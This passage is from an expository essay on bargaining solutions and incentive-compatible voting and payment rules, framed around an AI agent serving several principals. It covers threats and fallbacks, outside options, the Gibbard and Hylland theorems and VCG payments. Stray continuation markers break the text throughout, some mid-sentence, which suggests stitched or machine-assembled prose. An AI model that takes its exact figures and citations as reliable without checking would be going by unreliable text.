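(highest possible total) / 2 + (relative advantage)

The highest total is $240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach, so each starts with $120. The relative advantage comes from a hypothetical contest in which each seller tries to maximise half the difference between their own profit and the other's. Both would go to the beach, where the second seller would make $50 more than the first. Half of that, $25, moves from the first seller to the second, so the values are $95 and $145. In practice, the first seller goes to the airport, the second goes to the beach, and the second pays the first $55.

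Treating the contest as the fallback gives the same result. If both sellers go to the beach, they earn $50 and $100. Cooperation adds $90 to their total, and they split that gain equally. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that every two-person game splits in exactly one way into a game of shared interests and a game of pure conflict, which makes the value easy to compute.

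In this example, the threats are harmless. Each seller earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both would go there even if they failed to agree. Now suppose the first seller could also spend the day spreading rumours about the second seller's food, which would leave both of them with no profit. She would never want to do this, since the beach pays better. But having the option raises her relative advantage from −$25 to 0, because the rumours would put her level with her rival. The values become $120 each, so she gains $25 from a threat that would lose her money if she carried it out.

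*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives a starker case. Suppose you gain an option that you don't care about and that somebody else would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value lets you demand $500 for not using it. If nothing else is at stake, the highest total is 0 and your relative advantage is half of $1,000, so the values are $500 for you and −$500 for your victim. Parties who expect an agent to use this rule therefore have a reason to invent new ways of hurting each other.

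The rule can also produce deals that most people would find fair rather than extortionate. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one person can do a favour that costs her $1 and brings the other $3. She does it in return for $2, and each ends up $1 better off. The formula treats refusing to help the same way as threatening to harm, because both widen the gap between the two parties if talks fail.

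The idea is harder to extend beyond two parties because any group might threaten the rest. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) defines a value for any number of players that accounts for their ability to make threats and to share information selectively. With two players, it equals the coco value.

### Taking the fallback from what parties would really do

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only value that satisfies six axioms, so anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one axiom. Diffractor rejects monotonicity in actions, which says that gaining an option can never lower a party's value. The game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If that driver gains a wheel, the opponent can insist that the driver swerve some of the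 time, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

The proof uses the axiom roughly as follows. If the first seller could only spread rumours, the second would accept the coco value to avoid a worse result. Giving the first seller back her other options can't lower her value, so she must get at least as much in the full game. The essay objects to this last step. We might pay someone whom bad luck had left with only a harmful option, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose a different one.

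Diffractor proposes using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback. In a correlated equilibrium, each party receives a recommended action based on a shared random signal, and no party can gain by deviating while the others follow their recommendations. The parties then split the gains from agreement equally. In the hot-dog example, the first seller always earns more at the beach than by spreading rumours, so rumours are never part of an equilibrium. The fallback stays at $50 and $100, and she gets $95 whether or not she can spread them. Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one.

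Many games have more than one correlated equilibrium, and the essay admits that it offers no principle for choosing among them. In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so the drivers would argue about the fallback instead of the agreement. The essay also admits that its proposal is hard to extend to three or more parties, because what a group could get by itself depends on whether the others would join forces against it, act separately or fight each other.

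One commenter on the essay defended the coco value using updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have been best to adopt in advance. On this view, if committing to a harmful threat wins a better agreement, adopting that policy is rational, and an opponent can't dismiss the threat as a bluff. This is a serious objection to calling such threats irrational, but a designer can accept it and still use a rule that doesn't reward threats, since parties have less reason to make threats that gain them nothing.

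The same commenter noted that an equilibrium fallback gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If the first seller came to enjoy spreading rumours as much as earning $60, she really would spread them if the talks failed. The fallback would become $60 for her and nothing for her rival, and she would get $150 from the agreement. The commenter didn't think this was a strong argument, because the scheme doesn't ensure honest reporting anyway.

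Another suggestion was to use whatever happens when talks break down as the fallback. That would make each party willing to accept the agreement, but nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent. An agent could learn from the occasions when talks do fail, if there are enough of them. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, develop the same idea more formally. They derive the agreement from a function that predicts how open conflict over any given set of outcomes would end. Their solution can be read as the limit of a series of partial agreements, each of which reflects the parties' relative power at that stage.

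An agent with a few known principals can use the equilibrium idea even without a full theory. For each fallback a party claims, the agent can ask whether the party would still choose it if doing so had no effect on the negotiation. Ana's other work would pass this test, but cancelling Ben's lease would fail unless she had another reason to do it.

### Offers from outside the talks

Even a real alternative should perhaps have less influence than it does under the Nash rule. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986 that an outside offer should affect an agreement only if the party would otherwise take it. At M, Ana gets 0.6, so her threat to leave for something worth 0.4 isn't believable. Ben can ignore it, and the agreement stays at M. If her offer were worth 0.7, she would leave M for it, so the agreement would have to move just enough to match it, giving her 0.7 and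 Ben 0.55. Using that offer as her threat point under the Nash rule would instead give her 0.883 and him 0.275.

This principle separates an outside offer, which ends the talks when someone accepts it, from the situation the parties live with during the talks, which is the appropriate threat point. An agent can compute the Nash outcome from S and then check whether any party has a real alternative that beats it. If so, the agent moves along the frontier until that party is willing to stay. Ana then gains nothing by developing alternatives that are worse than the agreement, and a better one gets her only what that alternative is worth.

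Parties can still manipulate this approach. If Ben had an outside offer worth 0.85, the agent would have to match it, which would leave Ana with 0.4. She could get back to 0.6 by sabotaging his offer. She could also lower his threat point itself by making the waiting unpleasant for him, as a strike does for an employer.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside-option principle against the common practice of using outside offers as disagreement payoffs. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and one has an outside offer of $40. The common practice predicts that this person gets $70 and the other $30, while the principle predicts $50 each. If the offer is $60, the common practice predicts $80 and $20, and the principle predicts $60 and $40. The experimental results favoured the principle.

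Later writers call the two methods "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out". Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, adapted both to informal deals between people who want to keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation. They extended each method in two ways and tested the four resulting models. A version of deal-me-out that accounts for temptation clearly performed best in their experiment.

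### How far real agreements follow the fallback

When nobody can leave early and the parties receive their fallbacks only if the talks fail, theory predicts that the fallbacks should matter a great deal. For two risk-neutral people who divide $100, with fallbacks of d₁ and d₂ dollars, all the well-known bargaining rules give the first person

(100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If your fallback rises by a dollar, you should therefore get 50 cents more, and if the other person's rises by a dollar, you should get 50 cents less.

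Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this in the laboratory. Their subjects bargained with changing opponents and knew the amount to divide and both sides' fallbacks, which were drawn at random. They responded only about half as strongly as the theory predicts, both to their own fallback and to their opponent's. At that rate, someone with a $40 fallback who divides $100 with an opponent who has none would get $60 instead of the predicted $70. The pattern held in early and late rounds and under moderate changes in the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion can't explain the weak response but that a simple model of concern for the other person can.

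People might be reluctant to exploit a fallback they got by random draw. A second experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), had subjects earn their fallbacks through a simple, repetitive task. Some pairs then played a demand game, in which both people name an amount at the same time and receive it only if the two amounts add up to no more than the total. Other pairs had a fixed time to exchange offers freely. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fallback was worth more than half the total, so an equal split would have cost that person money.

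Subjects underused their bargaining position most in the demand game when an equal split was acceptable to both. In that game, incompatible demands leave both players with their fallbacks, which makes an obvious division like half each attractive. Subjects responded more to their position when they could exchange offers, and more again when one of them stood to lose from an equal split. They responded about as strongly as the theory predicts only when both conditions held.

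The appeal of an equal split can completely override a fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one person's fallback was worth about 80% of the total and the other's was worth little or nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, so the person with the better fallback got much less than they could have had alone. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the deal together, which may have made it harder to insist on more.

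These findings show that the Nash rule can reward a change in fallback about twice as much as people do when they bargain for themselves. Principals who would have settled for a nearly equal split may be surprised by what an agent does with the same information. The rule's stronger response also gives parties more reason to move their threat points than they would have without the agent. The findings don't settle how an agent should treat fallbacks.

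### Fallbacks that only one party knows

Ana might claim to have an alternative worth 0.4. If the agent believes her, the Nash rule gives her 0.733, as before. If the agent can't check, it has to decide how much weight to give unverified claims, and van Damme and Lang's results suggest that it should often give them none.

In this model, two parties know how much each values every possible agreement, but each party's fallback is private. Both know that some agreement is better for them than none. The parties report their fallbacks to a mechanism, which then picks an outcome. The question is whether an efficient mechanism, which never ends in disagreement, can give a party more when its fallback is better.

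If the two parties' fallbacks are statistically independent, an efficient mechanism can't both reward Ana for a better fallback and keep her honest about it. An efficient mechanism never leaves Ana with her fallback, so her fallback doesn't affect how she ranks the outcomes her reports could bring. If claiming 0.4 gets her more than claiming 0, she will claim 0.4 whichever is true. The mechanism can keep her honest only by giving both claims the same expected payoff.

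Van Damme and Lang prove that an efficient mechanism can't respond to fallbacks if the frontier is a straight line and every combination of fallbacks is possible. This holds even when the fallbacks are correlated. For example, if Ana and Ben are competing for the same outside job, her having an offer makes it likely that he has none, so he has some reason to believe her when she claims one. But on a straight frontier, one party's gain is the other's loss, so the reports work like moves in a game with a constant total. In such a game, each party can secure a certain average payoff whatever the other does, and the two secure payoffs add up to the total. If Ana expected more than her secure payoff with some fallbacks and never less with others, Ben would on average get less than his, which he can prevent. She must therefore expect the same payoff whatever her fallback is.

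One of their examples resembles the earlier draw for $100, in which the more cautious person got the better chance of winning. Two people must either give a dollar to one of them or take 25 cents each. Suppose their attitudes to risk are private, but both are known to prefer an even chance of the dollar to the 25 cents. Then every efficient mechanism that treats the two alike must give each an even chance of the dollar.

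The theorem can fail with three parties if their fallbacks are correlated. With two parties and a frontier that isn't straight, it still holds if one of them has at most two possible fallbacks, but not always if both have three. In van Damme and Lang's counterexample, each party is either weak or one of two strong types, and a strong party almost always faces a weak one. Strong parties get about 0.75 and weak ones about 0.58. If both claim to be strong, the mechanism gives one its favourite outcome and the other its worst, and which party gets which depends on whether they claim to be the same type. A weak party that pretends to be strong will probably meet a strong opponent and can expect only about 0.5, so it does better by being honest. The example works only because both parties have very precise beliefs about each other, which an agent can seldom count on.

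The alternative is to accept some failed negotiations. Suppose Ben's fallback is 0, and Ana's is either 0 or 0.4. If she claims 0, the agent picks M. If she claims 0.4, it picks the Nash outcome worth 0.733 to her with probability 9/11, and otherwise declares the talks failed. If her true fallback is 0, claiming 0.4 is worth 0.733 × 9/11 = 0.6 to her, so she gains nothing by lying. If her true fallback is 0.4, the same claim is worth 0.673, because she still gets 0.4 when the talks fail, so she prefers to make it. The agent therefore learns her true fallback, but when it is 0.4, the talks fail 18% of the time, even though both parties would have preferred M to failure.

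Van Damme and Lang doubt that such a mechanism can last. Once the agent announces a failure, Ana and Ben both want to reopen the talks, and if they expect to do so, the announcement no longer deters lying. They conclude that a rule should be efficient whenever renegotiation is possible, even though it then can't respond to private fallbacks. This applies to most shared agents, because their principals can usually replace one instruction with another. Insisting on equal gains over private fallbacks can be far more wasteful. When parties with independent fallbacks are dividing a surplus and have no money to pay each other, an egalitarian mechanism leaves both no better off than they would be without an agreement.

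An efficient mechanism for two parties can therefore often choose the same outcome every time without using reports about fallbacks, so the parties don't have to reveal sensitive information. M would work for Ana and Ben as long as her fallback is certain to be below 0.6 and his below 0.7. But if hers might be 0.7 and his might be 0.6, even if never both at once, no single outcome is sure to give both of them at least their fallbacks, because giving her 0.7 leaves him at most 0.55. The agent would then need evidence it can check, such as a signed offer.

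## How much truth-telling a rule can guarantee

Under the normalised sums and bargaining rules described so far, Ana or Ben could often gain by misreporting their utilities. Theorems proved since 1973 greatly limit which rules can prevent this when the agent can't use payments or tie several decisions together. The limits depend on whether the rule must be strategy-proof, so that honesty is best whatever the other party reports, or only Bayesian incentive-compatible, so that honesty is best on average.

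### Rules without lotteries

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1970s. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, restates it for rules that use the parties' rankings to pick one option without any element of chance. If the parties may rank the options in any order, every such rule has at least one of these properties:

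- Some party can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.
- One party always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't help. Suppose that, with Ana's report fixed, a rule chose Y for some of Ben's utility reports and M for others with the same ranking. Ben prefers Y to M whatever his exact utilities are, so he would always submit a report that leads to Y. A strategy-proof rule without lotteries therefore can't depend on how strongly the parties prefer one option to another, and the theorem applies to it.

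Limiting a rule to two outcomes isn't always bad. The agent could choose M unless one of the parties prefers S. Neither party can gain by lying about that, and honest reports give them 0.6 and 0.7. But somebody has to choose M before hearing any reports, and if Ana and Ben both liked another outcome best, such as X, they would still get M.

### Rules with lotteries

Gibbard's 1977 paper extends the theorem to rules that turn rankings into a lottery over the options. Gibbard calls a rule unilateral if only one party's report can affect the result, and duple if it only ever chooses between two fixed options. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. This result assumes that no party ranks two options equally. If ties are allowed, a few more rules are strategy-proof, such as one that lets a second party choose among a dictator's tied favorites.

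One of Gibbard's examples is random dictatorship, where a randomly drawn party gets its favourite. In another, the agent draws two options at random and the parties decide between them by majority vote. With two parties, the agent can toss a coin when they disagree. X, M and Y each beat S and have an even chance against each of the other two, so each wins a third of the time. The table compares these rules with the choice between M and S.

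| Strategy-proof rule | Expected utilities (Ana, Ben) | Chance of X if both like it best |
|---|---|---|
| M, unless a party prefers S | 0.6, 0.7 | 0 |
| Vote on a random pair | 0.6, 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Even random dictatorship | 0.6, 0.55 | 1 |

For Ana and Ben's actual preferences, random dictatorship does worst. But it is the only one of the three rules sure to choose X when both want it most, and an agent that ignored such an agreement would be hard to defend. Gibbard proved that with at least three options, a strategy-proof rule that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another must be a mixture of dictatorships. If every lottery it produces must also be efficient by the parties' utilities, the same party must always be the dictator. An even draw between Ana and Ben is not efficient, because M is just as good for Ana and better for Ben.

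### Hylland's theorem

Gibbard's theorem for lotteries covers only rules that use rankings. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that offering parties suitable lotteries isn't enough to find out how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, even though they compare lotteries by expected utility.

Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. In their model, each party has a single favourite among at least three options and reports utilities from 0 to 1. They require unanimity, meaning that an option everyone likes best must win for certain. A rule is strategy-proof and satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

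The proof starts with two parties. Suppose Ana's favourite is X and Ben's is Y, but Ben likes X almost as much. He could get X for certain by claiming it was his favourite, so reporting honestly must get him something nearly as good. The rule therefore has to give almost all the probability to X and Y. Let λ be the probability that the rule picks Ana's favourite. λ can't depend on how she rates the other options, because she would then submit whichever ratings made it largest. Similar arguments show that λ is the same for every pair of favourites.

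Next, we show that a compromise never gets any probability. Under a strategy-proof rule, a party can't make an option less likely by raising its rating. So if M ever had a positive probability against X and Y, it would still have one when both parties rated it almost as highly as their favourites. Let x, y and q be the probabilities of X, Y and M in that case, leaving S aside.

Now imagine a different Ana, who likes M best, X almost as much, and Y not at all. If she is honest, she gets M with probability λ and Ben's favourite otherwise. If she pretends that X is her favourite and M a close second, she gets X or M with probability x + q. Honesty is best for her only if λ is at least x + q. The same argument for Ben requires 1 − λ to be at least y + q. Adding the two conditions gives

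1 ≥ x + y + 2q

But x, y and q add up to 1, so q must be 0. The proof extends the result to more parties by treating two of them as one, which reduces the problem to a smaller group.

The proof appeared in a journal in 2007, and the journal has also published an erratum, which anyone relying on the proof's details will need. The theorem doesn't depend on this proof alone, since Hylland had his own and Shasikanta Nandeibam has given another.

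Other rules can meet both conditions in one narrow case, where parties can't distinguish very similar utilities. Any two options that a party values differently must then differ in utility by at least a fixed amount, called the grid size. For example, two parties might choose among three options, with each party's favourite normally having a 50% chance. If their favourites differ and both rate the third option above 0.5, the agent could move some probability to this compromise, taking equal amounts from the two favourites. If it moved too much, a party that liked the compromise best would pretend to prefer its second choice. With a grid size of 0.1, the agent can move up to 1/11 of the probability without making such a lie worthwhile, and with a grid size of 0.01 it can move only 1/101. Dutta and colleagues prove that as the grid size approaches zero, a sequence of such rules can only converge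 to a random dictatorship.

### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship resists most of the manipulations in earlier sections. Rescaled utilities, clones, false threat points and decoys that nobody likes best have no effect on it. It can also give all parties an equal chance of being picked as dictator.

Its main drawback is that it never chooses an option that isn't somebody's favourite, such as M. Changing the odds between Ana and Ben doesn't make up for this. If Ana wins the draw with probability p, she gets 0.2 + 0.8p and Ben gets 1 − 0.9p. She needs p to be at least one half to match the 0.6 she gets from M, but then Ben gets at most 0.55, compared with 0.7 from M.

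The loss can be much larger in a big group. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters have 1,000 different favourites, but all rank the same option second. Random dictatorship never chooses that option. If each voter values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and other people's favourites at 0, then picking the dictator with equal probability gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001.

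The chosen dictator also has no reason to consider what the others lose. If somebody proposes F, which was worth 1.01 to Ben and −1 to Ana, Ben will choose it over Y whenever he wins the draw, gaining 0.01 while Ana loses 1.2. The rule is easier to accept when the parties have no good compromise. If M were worth only 0.3 to each of them, both would prefer the draw to M.

### Can influence rise smoothly with intensity?

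Hylland's theorem requires unanimity, so a designer might drop that condition and let a party's influence rise gradually with the intensity it reports. One way is to make each option's probability proportional to its total reported utility. Honest reports from Ana and Ben would then give X, M and Y chances of 31%, 36% and 33%. If Ben multiplies his numbers by ten, the chance of Y rises to 52% and his expected utility rises from 0.62 to 0.79. Range normalisation makes that lie ineffective, but he can still gain by rating M at 1 and X at 0, which gives him an expected utility of 0.64.

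Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, show that the problem goes beyond this formula. They prove that a strategy-proof rule can use only rankings if it satisfies a condition called uniform cone continuity. Hold the other parties' reports fixed, and let f(v) be the lottery that results when one party reports the utilities v. The condition is that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two reports v and v′ with the same ranking,

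if ‖v − v′‖ < δ, then ‖f(v) − f(v′)‖ < ε

where the bars measure distance. So a small enough change in the reported numbers must have only a small effect on the lottery. The result can still jump when the ranking changes. The important detail is that one δ must work for all reports with the same ranking, including those in which every utility is close to zero.

The proof first shows that rescaling a report doesn't change the lottery. The reports v and v/1,000 represent the same preferences over gambles, so if they led to different lotteries, the party would have to be indifferent between the two. Ehlers and colleagues show that such differences can occur only in exceptional cases, which continuity rules out. Dividing any two reports with the same ranking by a large enough number brings them within δ of each other, so their lotteries must be within ε. The division didn't change either lottery,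 so the original lotteries must also be within ε. Since this holds for any ε, they are the same.

Ordinary continuity, where δ can depend on the report, gives only the first half of this conclusion. The rule must ignore the unit and zero of each party's scale, but it can still use intensity. Ehlers and colleagues give an example with one party, who ranks three options a, b and c in that order. On a scale where a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, b is worth θ. The rule uses these probabilities:

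| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| a | 1/2 − θ²/4 |
| b | θ/2 |
| c | 1/2 − θ/2 + θ²/4 |

A party that reports t instead of θ gets an expected utility of 1/2 − t²/4 + θt/2, which is largest when t equals θ, so the party does best by reporting honestly. The chance of b rises smoothly, from 30% when the party values it at 0.6 to 40% when it values it at 0.8. But c, the worst option, always has more than a 25% chance of being chosen. An agent serving several parties could draw one at random and apply the rule to that party's report. If all the parties ranked the options the same way, the agent would then choose their least favorite more than a quarter of the time.

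Uniform continuity is a strong condition for unnormalised reports. Changing a party's utilities from (0.002, 0.001, 0) to (0.002, 0.0015, 0) moves one number by 0.0005, but on a normalised scale the middle option rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A rule that normalises and then responds to intensity will treat these reports quite differently, so it fails the condition. Hylland's theorem is therefore the more serious obstacle for an agent that normalises. A strategy-proof rule can have weights that respond smoothly to intensity, but not if an option that every party likes best must always win.

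A milder continuity condition is enough in at least one other setting. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, study three people who each receive one of three objects by lottery. They show that an efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule must use only people's rankings of the objects if it is continuous on normalised utilities. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others get without changing their own lottery. Whether the result extends to larger groups is still open.

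### Honesty on average

If parties are unsure what the others will report, a designer can use the weaker Bayesian standard. The revelation principle makes this standard easier to study. If a procedure achieves a result in equilibrium, a rule that asks the parties for their private information and gives them no reason to lie can achieve it too. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers, including Roger Myerson, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

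Myerson applied this idea to bargaining in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, a 1977 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1979. He first identified the expected utilities that Bayesian incentive-compatible rules can provide, then used a generalised Nash product to choose among them. The need for honesty therefore limits the possible agreements from the start, just as the menu does.

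Suppose everyone knows Ana's utilities, but Ben could be either of two types. The first type rates M at 0.7 and X at 0.1, as before. The second rates them at 0.51 and 0. Under the Nash rule, the first type would pretend to be the second, because lying raises his payoff from 0.7 to 0.77. The agent can prevent this by choosing M if Ben reports the first type and, if he reports the second, a lottery that gives X a 20% chance and M and Y 40% each. The first type gets 0.7 from either report, so he has no reason to lie. The second gets 0.604 from the lottery and would get only 0.51 by lying.

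The lottery is slightly wasteful, because an 80% chance of M and a 20% chance of Y would give Ana the same 0.52 and the second type 0.608. But if the agent offered that lottery, the first type would claim to be the second, because it is worth 0.76 to him. The agent has to include some chance of X to make the lottery less attractive to someone who likes M.

Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) gives another generalisation of the Nash rule for such cases. It selects an incentive-compatible rule that is both fair and efficient when the parties' payoffs are measured in "virtual" utility, which adjusts each type's utility for the temptation of other types to imitate it. In the example, the agent would treat the second type as liking M even less than he does, which makes a gamble between X and Y look better by comparison.

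### Why full efficiency is out of reach

The two-type example works because the agent knows a lot about Ben. When a party's intensity can take any value, even the best rule that meets the weaker standard achieves less than the agent could if it knew everyone's utilities.

Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl showed this in 2009 for two parties with opposite rankings of three options. Suppose Ana rates X at 1 and Y at 0, Ben does the reverse, and each privately rates the third option, M, somewhere between 0 and 1. X and Y each have a total utility of 1, so an agent maximizing the total should choose M when its two ratings add up to more than 1, and can otherwise toss a coin between X and Y.

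Say Ana's true rating of M is a, and she thinks Ben's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she reports r, the agent chooses M with probability r, so her expected utility is

ra + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 + r(a − 1/2)

She does best by reporting 1 if a is above one half and 0 if it is below. The rule needs exact ratings, but the parties would give only extreme ones.

Under a simpler rule, the agent asks each party whether it prefers M to the coin toss and chooses M only if both do. Neither party can gain by lying. If both ratings are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average total is 1.125, compared with 1 for a coin toss alone and 1.167 for an agent that knew the true ratings. The simpler rule therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. This doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, because the agent already knows how each party ranks the options.

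Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, extend the impossibility to any number of parties and options. They prove that a rule is both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive-compatible if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is ex ante efficient if, before the parties learn their own utilities, no other rule offers each of them at least as much on average and some of them more. The result holds however the parties' utilities are correlated, as long as every combination between 0 and 1 is possible and the joint distribution has a density.

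The first step of the argument is a proof that an ex ante efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Unless one party has all the weight, at least one party has a positive weight of no more than half the total. That party does better on average by reporting 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst, even if its true values for them are 0.8 and 0.3, because exaggerating can never hurt it and sometimes changes the choice in its favour.

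Ehlers and colleagues had already proved a similar result for cases where a party can't learn anything about the others' utilities from its own. Removing that restriction matters for a shared agent, since people who live or work together often have similar tastes. Both results assume utilities on a common scale that the parties can stretch, so they don't directly cover a rule that counts every party's best option as 1 and its worst as 0. Börgers and Postl's example covers one such case, because its utilities are already normalised.

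### What intensity can still add

An agent that gives up full efficiency can still take intensity into account. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, studies settings with at least three options, where each party's utilities are independent of the others'. The options are symmetric beforehand, so nobody has a reason to expect one to be more popular than another. He proves that if there are at least five parties and their utilities follow the same distribution, some Bayesian incentive-compatible rule that uses intensity produces a higher average total utility than any rule that uses only rankings.

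Kim also works through an example with two parties and three options. Each party's best option is worth 1 to it, its worst is worth 0, and its middle option is equally likely to be worth anything in between. The best rule that uses only rankings is the Borda count, which gives each party's options scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 and chooses the option with the highest total. Under Kim's rule, each party also reports whether its middle option is worth at least 0.707. If it is, that option scores 0.854, the average value of a middle option above the threshold, and otherwise it scores 0.354.

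Claiming a high value makes the middle option more likely and both of the others less likely. A party is indifferent to this change if its middle option's value is exactly at the threshold and gains from it if the value is higher, so every party does best on average by answering honestly. The average total utility is 117/72, compared with 114/72 for the Borda count. An agent that could see all the true utilities would reach 118/72, so here too a yes-or-no question achieves three quarters of the gain possible with full information about intensity.

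Kim's result is consistent with the impossibility theorems. Kim compares honest rules with rules based on rankings, while Kikuchi and Koriyama compare them with the best that any rule could do. An honest rule can do better than the ranking-based rules and still fall short of the best possible. Kim's rule also changes abruptly at the threshold, so it doesn't meet the uniform continuity condition.

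Kim's rule is not strategy-proof either. Suppose Ana ranks the three options a, b, c and values b at 0.6, and she learns that Ben ranks them c, b, a with a low value for b. If both are honest, a and c tie and her expected utility is 0.5. If she claims a high value for b, it wins and she gets 0.6.

The symmetry assumption is harder to satisfy in practice, because people who share an agent usually know which options are likely to be popular. Kim shows that in such cases even the Borda count can fail to be incentive-compatible. Suppose Ana values a at 1, b at almost 1 and c at 0, and expects Ben to rank them c, b, a. If both rank honestly, the three options tie, and breaking the tie at random gives her about two thirds on average. If she ranks b first instead, b wins and she gets almost 1.

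## Making exaggeration costly with payments, budgets and linked decisions

Most of the lies so far required little sacrifice. For example, when Ben rated M at 0.5 instead of 0.7 under the range-normalised sum, he made Y win and gave up nothing he wanted. A strong claim is easier to believe if the party must give up something else it values to make it, such as money, influence over another decision or part of its own share. Variance normalisation imposes this kind of trade-off within a single vote by fixing the variance of each party's utilities. An agent that can charge its principals, or that makes many decisions for them, can limit manipulation more than the no-payment theorems allow.

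### Charging each party for its influence

Suppose Ana and Ben value the options in money, at $1 for every 0.01 of utility in the original table. M is then worth $130 to them together, Y $120 and X $110. The best-known payment rule for such cases is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each party for the loss that its presence causes the others.

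Without Ben, the agent would choose X, which is worth $100 to Ana. With him, it chooses M, which is worth $60 to her, so he pays the $40 she loses. Without Ana, the agent would choose Y, which is worth $100 to Ben. M is worth $70 to him, so she pays the $30 he loses. The table shows what Ben would pay for each option he could bring about by changing his report.

| Choice | Worth to Ben | Ben pays | Left for Ben |
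|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| M | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| Y | $100 | $80 | $20 |

His old lie still makes Y win, but it now leaves him $10 worse off. The rule is strategy-proof for a simple reason. If v_A and v_B are Ana's reported and Ben's true values, then Ben's net gain from option a is

v_B(a) − [max v_A − v_A(a)] = v_B(a) + v_A(a) − max v_A

His report doesn't affect the last term, so he wants the agent to maximise the sum of his true value and Ana's reported value. The agent does this when he reports his value honestly.

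The argument holds only if utility is linear in money, meaning a dollar matters equally to Ben whatever he has paid and whichever option he gets. If he has only $30, he can't pay for M, and he would do better to understate his values for both M and Y so that X wins. Measuring utility in dollars also gives richer parties a larger effective weight. If Ana inherited a fortune and would pay twice as much for every option, X would win with $210 against $190 for M.

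The $70 that the agent collects also has to go to someone. If it goes to an outsider, Ana and Ben are left with $30 each. Both would do better with a free coin toss between X and Y, which would be worth $60 to her and $55 to him. Giving each of them half of the money back would solve this but destroy the incentive to be honest. For example, Ben could claim that Y is worth $109. M would still win, by $130 to $129, but Ana's payment would rise by $9 and Ben would get half of the increase. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that if the parties may value the options in any way, no strategy-proof rule can always both choose the most valuable option and return everything it collects. The company that runs the agent is a poor recipient for the money, since it would profit from disagreements among its users.

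Parties can defeat the rule by acting together. If Ana and Ben both claim that M is worth $100, M wins and neither pays anything, because neither now seems to lose anything from the other's presence. Each lie only lowers the other person's bill, so the one who tells it neither gains nor loses by it.

That agreement harms only whoever was going to receive the money. An agreement can do much more harm when there is a third party. Suppose Carla values the status quo S at $200 and everything else at nothing. Honest reports lead to S, and Carla pays $130. If Ana and Ben each claim that M is worth $300, M wins with $600. Either claim alone would have been enough to beat S, so the agent calculates that neither changed the result and charges them nothing. Carla loses something worth $200 to her so that the others can have something worth $130 to them. Ana wouldn't gain by doing this alone, because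 she would have to pay $130 for an option that she values at $60.

### When both sides must agree to trade

Payments have another limit when either party can refuse to take part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some worthwhile trades must then fail. In their theorem, a seller and a buyer have independent private values for an object, which can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No Bayesian incentive-compatible rule can then meet three conditions at once: the object is traded if and only if the buyer values it more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outside money is needed.

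An example from Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005), with its numbers converted to dollars, shows why. The seller's value is equally likely to be $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90, and the buyer's $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100. A buyer with a value of $40 can pretend that it is $20. He would then trade only when the seller's value is $10, which happens 20% of the time, and each trade would be worth $20 more to him than to a real $20 buyer. The rule must therefore give him an expected gain of at least $4 for reporting honestly. By the same reasoning, buyers with values of $60, $80 and $100 must expect at least $12, $24 and $40, so the average buyer must gain at least $16. The average seller must also gain at least $16. But if every worthwhile trade takes place, trading creates only $22 on average, $10 less than the $32 the two sides need.

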